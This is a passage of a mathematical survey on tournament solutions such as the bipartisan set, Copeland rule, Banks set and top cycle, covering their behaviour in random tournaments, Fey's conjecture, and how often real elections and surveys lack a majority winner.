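The number of members is always odd. The optimal probabilities are fractions, so we can scale them to whole-number weights with no common factor. The strategy breaks even against each of its members, so the members that beat any member x have the same total weight as those that x beats. The total weight minus x's weight is therefore even. This holds for every member, so the weights are either all even or all odd. They can't all be even, because 2 would be a common factor. So every weight is odd, and so is the total, which is possible only with an odd number of members. In one of Seedig's examples, the weights are 7, 7, 3, 3, 1, 1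 and 1, which total 23.

### Why the bipartisan set contains about half

In 1995 Fisher and Reeves found the exact distribution of the set's size in a uniform random tournament. The bipartisan set has k members with probability

C(n, k) / 2ⁿ⁻¹ if k is odd, and 0 if k is even.

This is the distribution of the number of heads in n coin tosses, given that the number is odd. For ten alternatives, the probabilities are:

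| Members of the bipartisan set | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.234 |
| 5 | 0.492 |
| 7 | 0.234 |
| 9 | 0.020 |

The first row gives the probability that a Condorcet winner exists. The set's average size is exactly n/2, and its spread grows only in proportion to √n. With 100 alternatives, the set has between 41 and 59 members about 95 percent of the time.

Brandl (2016), in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved a more general theorem that explains the formula. Each set with an odd number of alternatives has probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being the bipartisan set.

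To see why, take a set S with an odd number s of members. Some choice of weights, possibly including negative ones, breaks even against every member of S. Such weights exist because a square table of payoffs has determinant zero if it has an odd number of rows and swapping the players reverses every payoff. The parity argument shows that none of these weights is zero. If we reverse every result between one part of S and the rest of S, the weights in that part change sign. The reversed tournament is just as likely as the original, so all sign patterns are equally likely. The weights give a strategy only if they all have the same sign, which has probability 1/2ˢ⁻¹. Each of the n−s alternatives outside S must also lose to this strategy on average, which has probability 1/2 for each one. Multiplying these probabilities gives 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, whatever the size of S.

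### The Copeland winner and its small lead

The Copeland rule selects every alternative only if each one wins exactly half of its contests. As Fey points out, this is impossible when the number of alternatives, n, is even and becomes very unlikely when n is large and odd.

In a large random tournament, a single alternative almost always has the top score. Richard Epstein stated this without proof in a 1967 book on gambling, and Malinovsky and Moon (2022) proved it in *On Round-Robin Tournaments with a Unique Maximum Score*. Ties for the top score become rarer as n grows because only a few alternatives come close to it, and their scores spread over a wider range. Malinovsky (2026), in *Distinct Extreme Scores in Random Round-Robin Tournaments*, showed that the k highest scores are also all different with high probability if k grows more slowly than (n/ln n)^(1/4).

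An alternative's number of victories has mean (n−1)/2 and standard deviation √(n−1)/2. The best of n alternatives is roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean, so the top score is approximately

(n−1)/2 + √((n−1) ln(n−1)/2).

Malinovsky and Moon credit this estimate to Peter Huber. The difference between the formula and the top score tends to zero when measured in standard deviations, but in victories it grows from about 3 with 100 alternatives to about 22 with 10,000. Malinovsky and Moon print the estimate as if the difference in victories also tended to zero. The scores and leads in the table come from a more accurate normal approximation, and the last column comes from Malinovsky and Moon's simulations.

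| Alternatives | Typical top score | Share of contests won | Average lead over the runner-up | Chance of a single top scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62 of 99 | 63% | 2 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 551 of 999 | 55% | 5 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 5,192 of 9,999 | 52% | 12 | 0.95 |

Fey warns that the winner is hardly better than the runner-up, but the formula printed for this has its inequality reversed. For every constant c > 0, the probability of a lead larger than cn tends to zero. The printed formula instead gives this limit for a lead smaller than cn. With 10,000 alternatives and c = 0.01, leads would then usually be at least 100 victories, when the average is about 12. The correct version holds because the runner-up does at least as well as the average of all the alternatives below the winner, which is about n/2. The lead therefore can't be much more than the winner's excess over n/2, which is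 only of order √(n ln n).

### The tournament equilibrium set

Thomas Schwartz proposed the tournament equilibrium set in 1990. It is the top cycle when only certain victories count. A victory of x over y counts only if x belongs to the tournament equilibrium set of the alternatives that beat y. Those alternatives form a smaller tournament, so we can apply the definition repeatedly until it becomes trivial.

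In the five-alternative tournament, a and e both beat b, but a beats e, so only a's victory over b counts. Similarly, the only victory over a that counts is d's, and the only victory over d that counts is b's. This leaves a cycle of a, b and d, and neither c nor e has a victory over any of them that counts.

The tournament equilibrium set always lies within the Banks set, so it could exclude alternatives even when the Banks set doesn't. In *A Computational Analysis of the Tournament Equilibrium Set*, Brandt, Fischer and colleagues proved that finding its members is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large tournament. Their improved algorithm took about three and a half minutes on average for random tournaments of 150 alternatives. According to Scott and Fey, a later version of this work reported that the set almost always contained every alternative in large uniform random tournaments.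 A plausible reason is that every alternative in such tournaments wins close to half of its contests, and most tournament solutions select everything when all alternatives win exactly half. But nobody has turned this into a proof for the tournament equilibrium set.

### Two "best" sets with nothing in common

Two tournament solutions can select entirely different alternatives. Brandt and Grundbacher (2023), in *The Banks Set and the Bipartisan Set May Be Disjoint*, constructed a tournament of 36 alternatives in which 27 form the Banks set and the other nine form the bipartisan set.

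Each of the nine beats four of the other eight and loses to four. Each of the 27 beats four of the nine and loses to five. The optimal strategy is therefore to name each of the nine with equal probability. But for any chain headed by one of the nine, some alternative among the 27 beats every member of the chain, so none of the nine is in the Banks set.

The nine alternatives in the bipartisan set have 19 victories each and the other 27 have 17, so the Copeland rule also selects the nine. The Banks set, and therefore the tournament equilibrium set within it, contains only alternatives with below-average scores. Fey's theorem implies that such tournaments are very rare when there are many alternatives, but this one shows that an alternative can be among the best by one reasonable standard and excluded by another.

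### Is a smaller set better?

Fey writes that the literature assumes "smaller is better". The obvious reason is that a group usually has to choose one alternative, and a rule that returns all of them doesn't narrow the choice.

In a uniform random tournament, though, the alternatives differ only in the results of the coin tosses. If we tossed all the coins again, an alternative left out of the original bipartisan set would have a one-half chance of being in the new one, the same as an alternative that was in the original. The original Copeland winner would be no more likely than any other alternative to win. Exclusion is therefore not evidence of any lasting difference between the alternatives.

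Brandt, Seedig and colleagues (2020) found a symmetry in the bipartisan set in *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions*. An alternative is in the set exactly when it gains on average against the optimal strategy for the other alternatives. Reversing all of its results turns that gain into a loss, and vice versa, so each tournament in which the bipartisan set includes the alternative has a counterpart in which it doesn't.

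They also found a limit on how selective a stable rule can be. A rule is stable if it selects the same set from two lists exactly when it selects that set from the two lists combined. Removing alternatives that a stable rule didn't select therefore can't change the result. The Copeland rule isn't stable. In the five-alternative tournament it selects only a, but if we remove c and e, then a, b and d have one victory each and it selects all three.

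Brandt, Seedig and colleagues proved that every stable rule selects at least half of the alternatives on average in a uniform random tournament. The bipartisan set is stable and selects exactly half on average, and no stable rule refines it. This is a good argument for the bipartisan set if the group wants both stability and a short list. Stability alone doesn't justify excluding any alternative, because the rule that always selects every alternative is also stable.

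The tournament equilibrium set illustrates the risk of preferring a rule because it selects fewer alternatives. Brandt, Seedig and colleagues give a tournament of 24 alternatives in which it is not stable, although researchers had long hoped that it was. It follows from earlier work that an alternative can also drop out of the set by gaining a victory. Seedig advises groups to choose a rule for properties like these rather than for the size of its selections.

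Another approach is to keep a large set and rank its members. *Margin of Victory in Tournaments* (2020) ranks them by how many results would have to change before each one dropped out. This can separate the alternatives even when a rule selects all of them, but in a random tournament the ranking again reflects only chance.

If the tournament records real votes, the results matter even when no alternative is better in any deeper sense. If a group draws one of 100 alternatives at random, using the optimal probabilities from the game, no alternative is more likely to beat the one drawn than to lose to it. A draw that gives all 100 the same chance does not guarantee this, because a Copeland winner with 62 victories would beat the alternative drawn 62 percent of the time. The bipartisan set can therefore help a group draw lots fairly, although its members are not necessarily better than the alternatives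 outside it. Seedig found a tournament of eight alternatives in which the one with the most victories is not in the bipartisan set.

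## Do these results survive when majorities come from rankings or when alternatives are unequal?

When an independent fair coin toss decides each contest, the top cycle, the uncovered set and the Banks set almost always contain every alternative. Rankings make the contests depend on one another, and differences in quality make some results more likely than others. Very weak conditions are enough for the top cycle to still contain every alternative, but not for the uncovered set or the Banks set, which can exclude most alternatives when rankings are random.

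### Bell's theorem on the top cycle

In *A Random Voting Graph Almost Surely has a Hamiltonian Cycle*, Bell (1981) proved that under the impartial culture the top cycle almost surely contains every alternative. The Hamiltonian cycle in the title passes through all the alternatives, which is possible exactly when the top cycle excludes none. Gehrlein states the theorem for the limit in which the numbers of alternatives and voters both tend to infinity. According to Fey, Bell used Niemi and Weisberg's normal approximation to handle the dependence between contests.

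We can see why the theorem is true by splitting each margin into strengths and noise, which have equal variances. The strongest of n alternatives has a strength of about t = √(2 ln n) standard deviations, and the weakest about −t. An alternative beats a stronger rival only if noise overcomes the gap in strength. A standard normal variable exceeds ct with probability of about n^(−c²), apart from logarithmic factors. This probability gives both the share of alternatives stronger than ct and the chance that noise overcomes a gap of ct.

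The hardest task is to get from the weakest alternative to the strongest. Consider routes that pass through an alternative near −t/4 and then one near t/4:

- About n^(15/16) alternatives have a strength near −t/4. The weakest alternative is 3t/4 below them, so it beats each with probability n^(−9/16), or about n^(3/8) of them in total.
- By symmetry, about n^(3/8) alternatives near t/4 beat the strongest.
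- The gap between these two groups is t/2, so a member of the lower group beats a member of the upper one with probability n^(−1/4). There are n^(3/4) such contests, which gives about n^(1/2) upsets.

Each upset completes a three-step route, so there are about √n such routes. The chance that a given pair of alternatives has no such route is small enough to rule this out for all pairs at once. In a very large electorate, any alternative can therefore replace any other in at most three majority votes.

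The conclusion also holds for any fixed odd number of voters from three up, although the normal approximation no longer applies. With three voters and n alternatives, let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be the shares of alternatives that each voter ranks below some alternative y. Apart from logarithmic factors, the product s₁s₂s₃ isn't much smaller than 1/n for any y. For the two voters who rank y highest, the product of the shares is then at least about n^(−2/3). Both therefore rank at least about n^(1/3) alternatives below y, so even the worst alternative beats many others.

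These defeated alternatives may be near the bottom of two lists, but their places on the remaining list are random, so some of them, such as z, are in its top sixth. z beats some w that is in the top third of two lists and below z on the other, where z is near the bottom. w beats every alternative that is in the middle third of all three lists, so y reaches the middle in three votes. If we reverse all the rankings, the same argument shows that the middle reaches any alternative in three votes.

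With three voters, though, a Condorcet winner is reliably absent only when there are more than 100 alternatives, because one still exists about a quarter of the time with 100.

### Fey's conjecture with few voters

Fey conjectured that the coin-toss results carry over to random rankings, but did not specify the number of voters. The conjecture is false for the uncovered set and the Banks set whenever the number of voters is fixed and odd.

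As in the spatial model, y covers x if all voters prefer y to x, so an alternative is uncovered only if no rival defeats it unanimously. With three voters, we can calculate the average number of alternatives that meet this condition.

Start with two voters and i alternatives, and go down one voter's list. The alternative in place j escapes unanimous defeat exactly when the other voter likes it best among the first j, which has probability 1/j. The expected number that escape is therefore

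H_i = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i.

Now add a voter and go down that voter's list. Only the i−1 alternatives above place i can unanimously defeat the one in that place. It escapes if none of them is also above it on both of the other lists. Among i alternatives ranked by two voters, H_i escape on average, so by symmetry each one does with probability H_i/i. Adding up over the n places gives

Σ H_i/i = (H² + H₂)/2,

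where H is the sum of 1/i and H₂ the sum of 1/i², with i running from 1 to n. The last step holds because the left side adds up 1/(ij) over all pairs with j ≤ i. H² counts every pair of different numbers twice but the pairs with i = j only once, so we add H₂ before halving.

For 100 alternatives, H is 5.187 and H₂ is 1.635, which gives 14.3. We can repeat the step for each additional voter:

| Voters | Expected number that escape unanimous defeat, out of 100 | Out of 10,000 |
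|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 49 |
| 5 | 44 | 426 |
| 7 | 73 | 1,633 |

These numbers are upper limits on the average size of the uncovered set, and so of the Banks set, because a rival can also cover an alternative without defeating it unanimously. For a fixed number of voters m, the numbers grow only like (ln n)^(m−1)/(m−1)!, so the share of alternatives in either set tends to zero.

*Majoritarian Assignment Rules* (2026) reports small uncovered sets in a related problem, where a group votes on how to assign objects to its own members. Of 1,000 random profiles with seven members, many had an uncovered set of only two assignments. Ties are common in that setting, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

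Unanimous defeats become rare as the electorate grows. A given alternative defeats another unanimously with probability 1/2ᵐ, so the expected number of such defeats is n(n−1)/2ᵐ. With 100 alternatives, this is 1.2 for 13 voters and 0.005 for 21. Unanimous defeats are very unlikely once m is well above 2 log₂ n, which is about 13 for 100 alternatives and 27 for 10,000. They are the simplest reason for covering, but covering can also occur without them.

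### Fey's conjecture with a very large electorate

In an unlimited electorate, the strongest alternative almost always covers the weakest. The weakest avoids this only if it beats the strongest or beats another alternative that does. To beat the strongest directly, it needs noise to exceed a gap of 2t, which happens with probability about n⁻⁴.

For a two-step route through an alternative of strength bt, the noise has to overcome gaps of (1+b)t and (1−b)t. An alternative has a strength near bt with probability n^(−b²), so a random alternative provides such a route with probability

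n^(−b²) × n^(−(1+b)²) × n^(−(1−b)²) = n^(−2−3b²).

This probability is largest when b = 0, so an average alternative is the most likely intermediary, but even then the probability is only n⁻². There are n possible intermediaries, so the expected number of routes is about 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. With 100 alternatives and typical strengths at the two ends, the expected number is about 0.002. The probability that the uncovered set contains every alternative therefore tends to zero, whereas Fey conjectured that it tends to one.

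In the limit, the uncovered set still excludes only a small share of the alternatives. The same calculation for an alternative of strength −ct gives

n^(1 − 2(1+c+c²)/3)

two-step routes to the strongest, again up to logarithmic factors. An average alternative has c = 0 and therefore about n^(1/3) routes. The exponent turns negative when c exceeds (√3−1)/2, or about 0.366. Only alternatives weaker than −0.366t are likely to be without a route, and they make up about n^(−0.134) of the list.

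That share falls so slowly that the limit poorly approximates it for lists of realistic length. To avoid being covered by the strongest alternative, a rival has to beat that alternative or beat another that beats it. The strongest of 100 alternatives typically loses to only three or four others, which tend to be strong themselves. The values in the table are derived from the normal distribution, with the top strength set at its average value.

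| Alternatives | Rivals that beat the strongest | Expected two-step routes from an average alternative to the strongest | Chance that the strongest covers an average alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| 10,000 | 32 | 1.4 | 0.26 |
| 1,000,000 | 290 | 5.0 | 0.006 |

With 100 alternatives, the strongest one alone covers more than half of them on average, so the uncovered set narrows the choice substantially. With an extremely long list, though, the uncovered set would include nearly every alternative.

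The Banks set excludes nearly every alternative in the limit. An alternative x belongs to it only if x heads a chain and no other alternative beats every member of that chain. Among alternatives whose strengths differ by less than one standard deviation, no result has a probability above 0.84, so a chain can contain at most a constant times ln n of them. All the strengths lie within a range of about 2t standard deviations, so no chain has more than a constant times (ln n)^(3/2) members.

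Now suppose every member of a chain is weaker than (1−ε)t, for some small fixed ε. Roughly n^ε alternatives are stronger than (1−ε/2)t, and each loses to a given member of the chain with probability at most n^(−ε²/4). Because the chain is so short, each of these strong alternatives beats all of it with probability close to 1 when n is large. The chance that all n^ε of them fail to do so is so small that, with high probability, every such chain has at least one strong alternative that beats all its members.

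A chain can therefore qualify x for the Banks set only if the chain has a member of nearly maximal strength. Since x heads the chain, x either is that member or beats it. Very few alternatives are that strong, and each loses to about √n others. So the Banks set contains at most √n of the n alternatives, up to a factor that grows more slowly than any power of n.

Fey's chains work in the coin-toss model because every superior has the same chance of beating each member. In a large electorate, the strongest alternatives almost always beat every member of a chain of ordinary ones, and an ordinary alternative rarely beats any alternative that could beat the strongest.

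These derivations let the number of voters go to infinity before the list gets long. As with the chance of a winner, the normal approximation is probably accurate once the number of voters is well above (ln n)². Neither the unanimity argument nor the normal approximation covers electorates between about 2 log₂ n voters and that size.

### Unequal alternatives and independent contests

The simplest model of unequal alternatives ranks them from strongest to weakest. In each contest, the weaker alternative wins with probability p, independently of the other contests. Setting p = 1/2 gives the uniform random tournament. Tomasz Łuczak, Andrzej Ruciński and Jacek Gruszka proved in 1996 that the top cycle in this model contains every alternative with high probability if pn tends to infinity.

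In *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments*, Christian Saile and Warut Suksompong drop the fixed order and let each pair have its own probability, anywhere between p and 1−p. This allows for "bogey teams", weak teams that often beat particular stronger ones. Saile and Suksompong prove that the same threshold applies to the top cycle, provided the contests are independent.

Saile and Suksompong's proof considers every way to split the alternatives into two groups and adds up the probabilities that every member of one group beats every member of the other. A direct estimate of this sum works only when p is at least of order ln n/n. To remove the logarithm, they find the pairwise probabilities that maximize the sum. Because the sum is linear in each pair's probability, it is largest when every contest has a favourite that wins with probability exactly 1−p. They then show that the worst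 case is when the favourites follow a consistent order, which reduces the problem to the simpler model. If p = c/n, with c at least 10 and n at least 4c, the top cycle excludes at least one alternative with probability at most 16c × e^(−c/2). For c = 20, this is about 1.5 percent.

The threshold can't be any lower, because the strongest alternative would then have a good chance of winning all its contests. In the ordered model with p = c/n, this happens with probability

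(1 − c/n)ⁿ⁻¹ → e^(−c).

The weakest alternative loses all its contests with the same probability that the strongest wins all of its contests. The top cycle contains every alternative only if neither happens. Łuczak and colleagues found that the probability of this tends to (1 − e^(−c))², where c is the number of alternatives times the upset probability. With 100 alternatives, the formula gives about 0.40 for an upset probability of 1 percent and 0.99 for 5 percent. A small upset probability is therefore enough to put the weakest alternative in the top cycle.

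The uncovered set needs a much higher p, of order √(ln n/n). In the ordered model, a two-step route from the weakest alternative to the strongest requires two upsets, so each intermediary provides one with probability p². If p = c√(ln n/n), the chance that none of them does is about

(1 − c² ln n/n)ⁿ ≈ n^(−c²).

There are fewer than n² ordered pairs of alternatives, so the expected number without a route of at most two steps is below about n^(2−c²), which tends to zero when c is greater than √2. The bound also holds in Saile and Suksompong's general model, because each side wins each contest there with probability at least p. By Moulin's theorem, any rule that satisfies Condorcet consistency, neutrality and expansion then also selects every alternative.

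To show that the order of magnitude is right, Saile and Suksompong take p to be at most 0.6√(ln n/n) in a model where one order determines all the favourites. The weakest alternative then beats at most about 0.61√(n ln n) others and almost certainly none of the n^0.49 strongest. Each of these strong alternatives has a probability of at least n^(−0.46) of beating everything the weakest beats. With n^0.49 of them, at least one almost certainly does so and covers the weakest. Counting the pairs near both ends of the order suggests that the change occurs at c = 1 in the ordered model, between the two constants they proved.

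With 10,000 alternatives, √(ln n/n) is about 3 percent, while 1/n is one hundredth of a percent. For upset probabilities between these values, the top cycle usually includes every alternative, but the uncovered set leaves some out. This difference doesn't appear in Fey's coin-toss model, where the upset probability is one half, far above both thresholds. Saile and Suksompong leave the question open for the Banks set. They think Fey's argument might extend to probabilities that stay within a constant range, but doubt it would work if the range widens as the number of alternatives grows.

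### How much do longer routes help?

The uncovered set allows paths of at most two steps, while the top cycle allows paths of any length. In *Generalized Kings and Single-Elimination Winners in Random Tournaments*, Pasin Manurangsi and Warut Suksompong worked out how the threshold changes between these two cases. Nearly all of the drop comes from allowing a third step, and the threshold stops falling after the sixth.

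| Longest route allowed | Upset probability at which every alternative qualifies | Order of magnitude for 10,000 alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps (uncovered set) | order √(ln n/n) | 0.03 |
| 3 or 4 steps | order ln n/n | 0.0009 |
| 5 steps | between 1/n and order (ln ln n)/n | 0.0001 to 0.0002 |
| 6 steps or more, up to the top cycle | well above 1/n | 0.0001 |

A third step helps so much because a path from x to y no longer requires a single alternative that x beats and that also beats y. The alternatives that x beats form one group, and those that beat y form another. A two-step path exists only if the groups share a member. If they don't, a three-step path still exists unless every member of the second group beats every member of the first.

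It is very unlikely that every member of one group beats every member of the other, even when the groups are small. Suppose fair coin tosses divide t alternatives between the groups. The members of the winning group must then have the highest scores among the t. At most one division satisfies this for each size of the winning group, so at most t+1 of the 2ᵗ divisions do. When p is of order ln n/n, the group sizes are of order ln n. Manurangsi and Suksompong show that, with a large enough constant, the probability of failure for a given pair is at most n^(−2.5), which stays small when summed over all n² pairs.

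Allowing a fourth step doesn't lower the threshold. If p is at most 0.1 ln n/n in the ordered model, then almost certainly some alternative y near the top beats everything outside the top group, and some x near the bottom loses to everything outside the bottom group. A route from x to y must then begin with a step within the bottom group and end with a step within the top group. Getting from the bottom group to the top group takes at least three steps, because no alternative in the middle both loses to a member of the bottom group and beats a member of the top group, so the whole route takes at least five steps.

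Manurangsi and Suksompong prove the six-step result using a hub, which is an alternative that beats more than n/4 − 1 others and loses to more than n/4 − 1 others. Every tournament has such an alternative. They choose the hub from the tournament in which every favourite wins, then add the random upsets. If p is well above 1/n, then almost certainly every alternative can reach the hub in three steps and the hub can reach every alternative in three. The exact threshold for five steps is known only in the ordered model, where it is also 1/n.

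Manurangsi and Suksompong also asked when most alternatives, rather than all, are uncovered. This already happens when p is a large multiple of ln n/n. In the ordered model, suppose p = c ln n/n and a share f of the list is below alternative x. A stronger rival y loses on average to cf ln n of the alternatives below x, and x beats nearly all of these. The chance that y loses to none of them is about n^(−cf). There are fewer than n such rivals, so x is almost certainly uncovered if cf is greater than 1. When c is large, therefore, only alternatives near the bottom are at risk of being covered. Manurangsi and Suksompong also show that when c is small, only a small fraction of alternatives are uncovered.

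A threshold of order ln n/n also determines whether an organiser can choose a knockout bracket that makes any given alternative win. To win a knockout among n alternatives, even the weakest must beat at least log₂ n others. Manurangsi and Suksompong prove that, above the threshold, such a bracket exists for every alternative with high probability and an efficient algorithm can find it.

These theorems assume that every pair has an upset probability of at least p, but their conclusions can hold without it. The impartial culture with an unlimited electorate is an example. Once we fix the alternatives' strengths, the contests are independent, so it is a case of Saile and Suksompong's general model. The weakest alternative beats the strongest with a probability of only about n⁻⁴, far below any of the thresholds. Every alternative can still reach every other in three steps, because alternatives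 of intermediate strength connect the weakest to the strongest.

### Voters with circular preferences

An earlier version of *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments* also has a model with a fixed odd number of voters, m = 2k−1. For each pair of alternatives, each voter prefers either one with a probability between q and 1−q, independently of that voter's other preferences.

An upset then requires k voters to prefer the less popular alternative, which has probability of order qᵏ when q is small. The earlier thresholds still apply with qᵏ in place of p. The top cycle contains every alternative if q is well above n^(−1/k), and so does the uncovered set if q is at least a sufficiently large multiple of (ln n/n)^(1/(2k)). With three voters and 10,000 alternatives, these expressions are 0.01 and about 0.17.

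These results do not settle Fey's conjecture, because the voters don't have rankings. Someone who decides each pair independently may prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. Saile and Suksompong suggest that we can regard such cycles as noise in the voter's true preferences. Gehrlein calls the model with q = 1/2 a "random culture". Its majority relation is a uniform random tournament for any odd number of voters.

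With three such voters and 100 alternatives, the uncovered set almost always contains all 100. With three voters who have random rankings, it contains at most 14 on average. In both models, all three voters prefer a given y to a given x with probability 1/8. If they have rankings, each of them then also prefers y to everything they rank below x, so y covers x. If they decide each pair separately, their agreement on y and x is independent of how y does against any other alternative.

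## What do real elections and simulations show?

When a large electorate with impartial preferences ranks seven candidates, there is no majority winner 37 percent of the time. Scottish council elections have seven candidates on average, and about 1 percent of them have no majority winner. The rate for small groups that vote on longer lists is between these two.

### Ranked ballots

Most elections can't show whether a majority winner existed, because voters mark only their favourite. Song (2021), in *Estimating the Probability of a Voting Cycle*, gives this as the main reason evidence is scarce. Van Deemen (2014), in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox*, reviewed the studies available at the time. By Song's count, these 47 studies covered only 265 elections between 1955 and 2010. Van Deemen concluded that the practical relevance of the paradox was "still unsettled".

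Todd and Volić (2026) had much more data. In *BallotRank*, they tested a new voting method on four collections of ranked ballots, which also show how often there is no majority winner. The last column of the table gives the probability under impartial culture, assuming a large electorate and the average number of candidates, so the comparison is approximate.

| Collection | Elections | Average candidates | Average voters | No majority winner | Impartial culture |
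|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1998–2024 | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 0.4% | 25% |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 1.3% | 37% |
| Australia, 2015–2023 | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 0% | 32% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 9 | 33 | 26.4% | 45% |

The first three collections are almost entirely political, apart from 28 officer elections of the American Psychological Association. Only 16 of their 1,936 elections lack a majority winner, and some of those may involve exact ties instead of cycles.

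The online polls come from a free service that anyone can use to run a ranked vote. The averages shown for them cover only the polls that have a winner. In groups this small, the chance of a majority winner depends on whether the number of voters is odd or even. By the normal approximation, the probability that nine options have a majority winner is about 0.55 for 33 impartial voters but only 0.33 for 32, because of ties. In the online polls, 74 percent have a majority winner, which is more often than with impartial voters but much less often than in political electorates.

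*BallotRank* assumes that every voter prefers one candidate in each pair, but Scottish voters often leave candidates unranked. *Proportionality in Practice* (2025) examined the 5.5 million ballots from these elections and found that 13 percent were complete and 14 percent ranked only one candidate.

Short ballots can hide a cycle. In one possible cycle, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. A voter with the ranking abc supports two of these results and opposes one, which adds one to the sum of the three margins. A ballot that names only a supports one result and opposes another, so it adds nothing. All three margins must be positive for the cycle to appear, and ballots with a single name can't raise their sum. If every voter named only one candidate, the first-place totals would put the candidates in order and there could be no cycle.

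The two American elections without a majority winner were a 2021 city council race in Minneapolis and a 2022 school board race in Oakland. In Minneapolis, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. In Oakland, Nick Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557 votes, Mike Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Each cycle depended on at least one narrow result. If eight voters had switched from Worlobah to Arab in the comparison between those two, Arab would have been the majority winner.

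A majority winner can also exist but lose the election. This happened in Burlington's 2009 mayoral election and Alaska's August 2022 special congressional election, which both used instant-runoff voting, a method that repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes. In Alaska, Nick Begich would have beaten both rivals head to head but was eliminated first. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) found, however, that instant-runoff voting almost always elects the majority winner.

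### Surveys of voters

Surveys can cover countries that don't use ranked ballots. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) used surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries. About 1,730 people per election rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. Barbaro and Kurella turned the ratings into rankings, treating equal ratings as indifference and putting unrated parties last.

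None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a majority cycle that prevented a winner. Of the 41 presidential elections, only Peru's in 2011 did, and that cycle disappeared when Barbaro and Kurella weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups. Replacing missing ratings with the median rating for the same party made no real difference to how often cycles occurred.

To check whether the results depended on who answered, the researchers redrew each sample 10,000 times. In 198 of the parliamentary elections, no redrawn sample had a cycle. The Dutch election of 2017 shows why a cycle can be unlikely even when results are close. Among 938 respondents, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 15 respondents, and the VVD beat the Greens by 8. A cycle would appear if both results were reversed while D66 still beat the Greens. But only about 5 percent of respondents ranked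 the Greens first, the VVD second and D66 third, which is the only strict ranking that supports both reversals.

Barbaro and Kurella cite a study of 196 parliamentary elections by Desai and Kalandrakis, who found that every election had at least one party that no other party beat. Because of ties, however, most had no party that beat every other outright. Cycles are therefore not a common obstacle in either study, but the results differ on how often there is a strict majority winner.

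Song used German surveys from 1977 to 2019, in which respondents rated about ten politicians on average. Of the 181,579 groups of three politicians that appeared together in a survey, 206 (0.11 percent) formed a cycle, including cycles with a tie. In a large impartial electorate, 8.8 percent would. The surveys produced an average of one such cycle for every five surveys, whereas impartial preferences would have produced about 16 in each.

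### How many alternatives do the sets select?

Since the top cycle, the uncovered set and the Banks set shrink to a single alternative when there is a majority winner, their average size depends heavily on how often one exists. With four alternatives, we can calculate it from the probabilities of the possible tournaments:

| Average number selected out of four | Top cycle | Uncovered set and Banks set | Copeland rule |
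|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 2.38 | 2.00 | 1.63 |
| Impartial culture, very large electorate | 1.44 | 1.35 | 1.26 |

Random rankings lead to much smaller sets than coin tosses do. In the 538 American elections, the sets are smaller still, with an average of 1.007 members. Every set has one member except two, one from Minneapolis and one from Oakland, which have three each.

Felix Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig studied set sizes using real data and simulated preferences, and this work is part of Seedig's thesis. Seedig concludes that the theorems about large sets are "far more negative" than the experiments. In real data, the top cycle "very rarely contains more than three alternatives".

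If the top cycle has exactly three members, the refinements can't narrow the choice. The three beat one another in a circle and each beats everyone outside the cycle, so a neutral rule, which ignores names, must treat them alike. The margin-of-victory ranking in *Margin of Victory in Tournaments* doesn't separate them either, because reversing one result is enough to remove any of the three.

To choose among them, a rule has to use something else, such as the size of each victory. The minimax rule picks the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest, who in Oakland was Hutchinson. Todd and Volić compared minimax and two similar rules on the 16 political elections without a winner. The three rules chose the same winner wherever ties didn't interfere, but BallotRank, which also uses margins, matched them in only six of the 16.

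Seedig also found that more realistic simulated majority relations, unlike those generated by coin tosses, often contain a component, which is a group of alternatives that all have the same results against every alternative outside the group. Two similar candidates might form one. In a uniform random tournament of 20 alternatives, two given alternatives have matching results against the other 18 with probability 1/2¹⁸, so the expected number of such pairs is below 0.001.

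Simulations with many candidates give more mixed results. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) generated 480 elections with 100 candidates and 100 voters from many models. A majority winner existed in 264 of them, or 55 percent, including nearly all the elections from some models with structured preferences but only one from the impartial culture. In 449 elections, the leading candidate had a Copeland score of at least 90, whereas a coin-toss tournament of this size typically has a top score of 62. But the strongest of 100 candidates also usually loses to only three or four others in a large electorate under the impartial culture, so a high score isn't a sign of realistic preferences.

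### Why real voters produce so few cycles

Having few serious candidates helps elections produce a majority winner, but it can't be the main reason they usually do. Song's rate of 0.11 percent is for groups of three politicians, yet it is about 80 times lower than the impartial-culture rate for three. Barbaro and Kurella found an even lower rate, 0.06 percent of all groups of three parties or candidates.

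Shared judgements explain more of the difference. Song's surveys included 41,512 pairs of politicians with different median ratings, and the politician with the lower median won the majority comparison in only 213 of them. If the politician with the higher median always won, politicians with different medians could not form a cycle. In the earlier terms, the differences in strength are so large that noise rarely reverses a result.

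Boehmer and Schaar (2023, *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Ranking Data*) collected 7,582 "elections" from sources such as sports results, music charts and university rankings, and removed voters and candidates until every ranking was complete. From each source they drew 500 elections with 15 candidates and 30 voters. The table compares the sources by how often two voters disagree about a pair of candidates. In the impartial culture, they disagree half the time.

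| Source of the rankings | Disagreement on a pair | Majority winner exists |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing, weekly rankings of fighters | 4% | 100% |
| American football, rankings by different media | 14% | 97% |
| Universities, by different criteria | 31% | 95% |
| Tour de France, by stage | 36% | 75% |
| Countries, by indicators of happiness | 42% | 78% |
| Cities, by indicators of quality of life | 47% | 37% |
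| All sources together | 25% | 86% |

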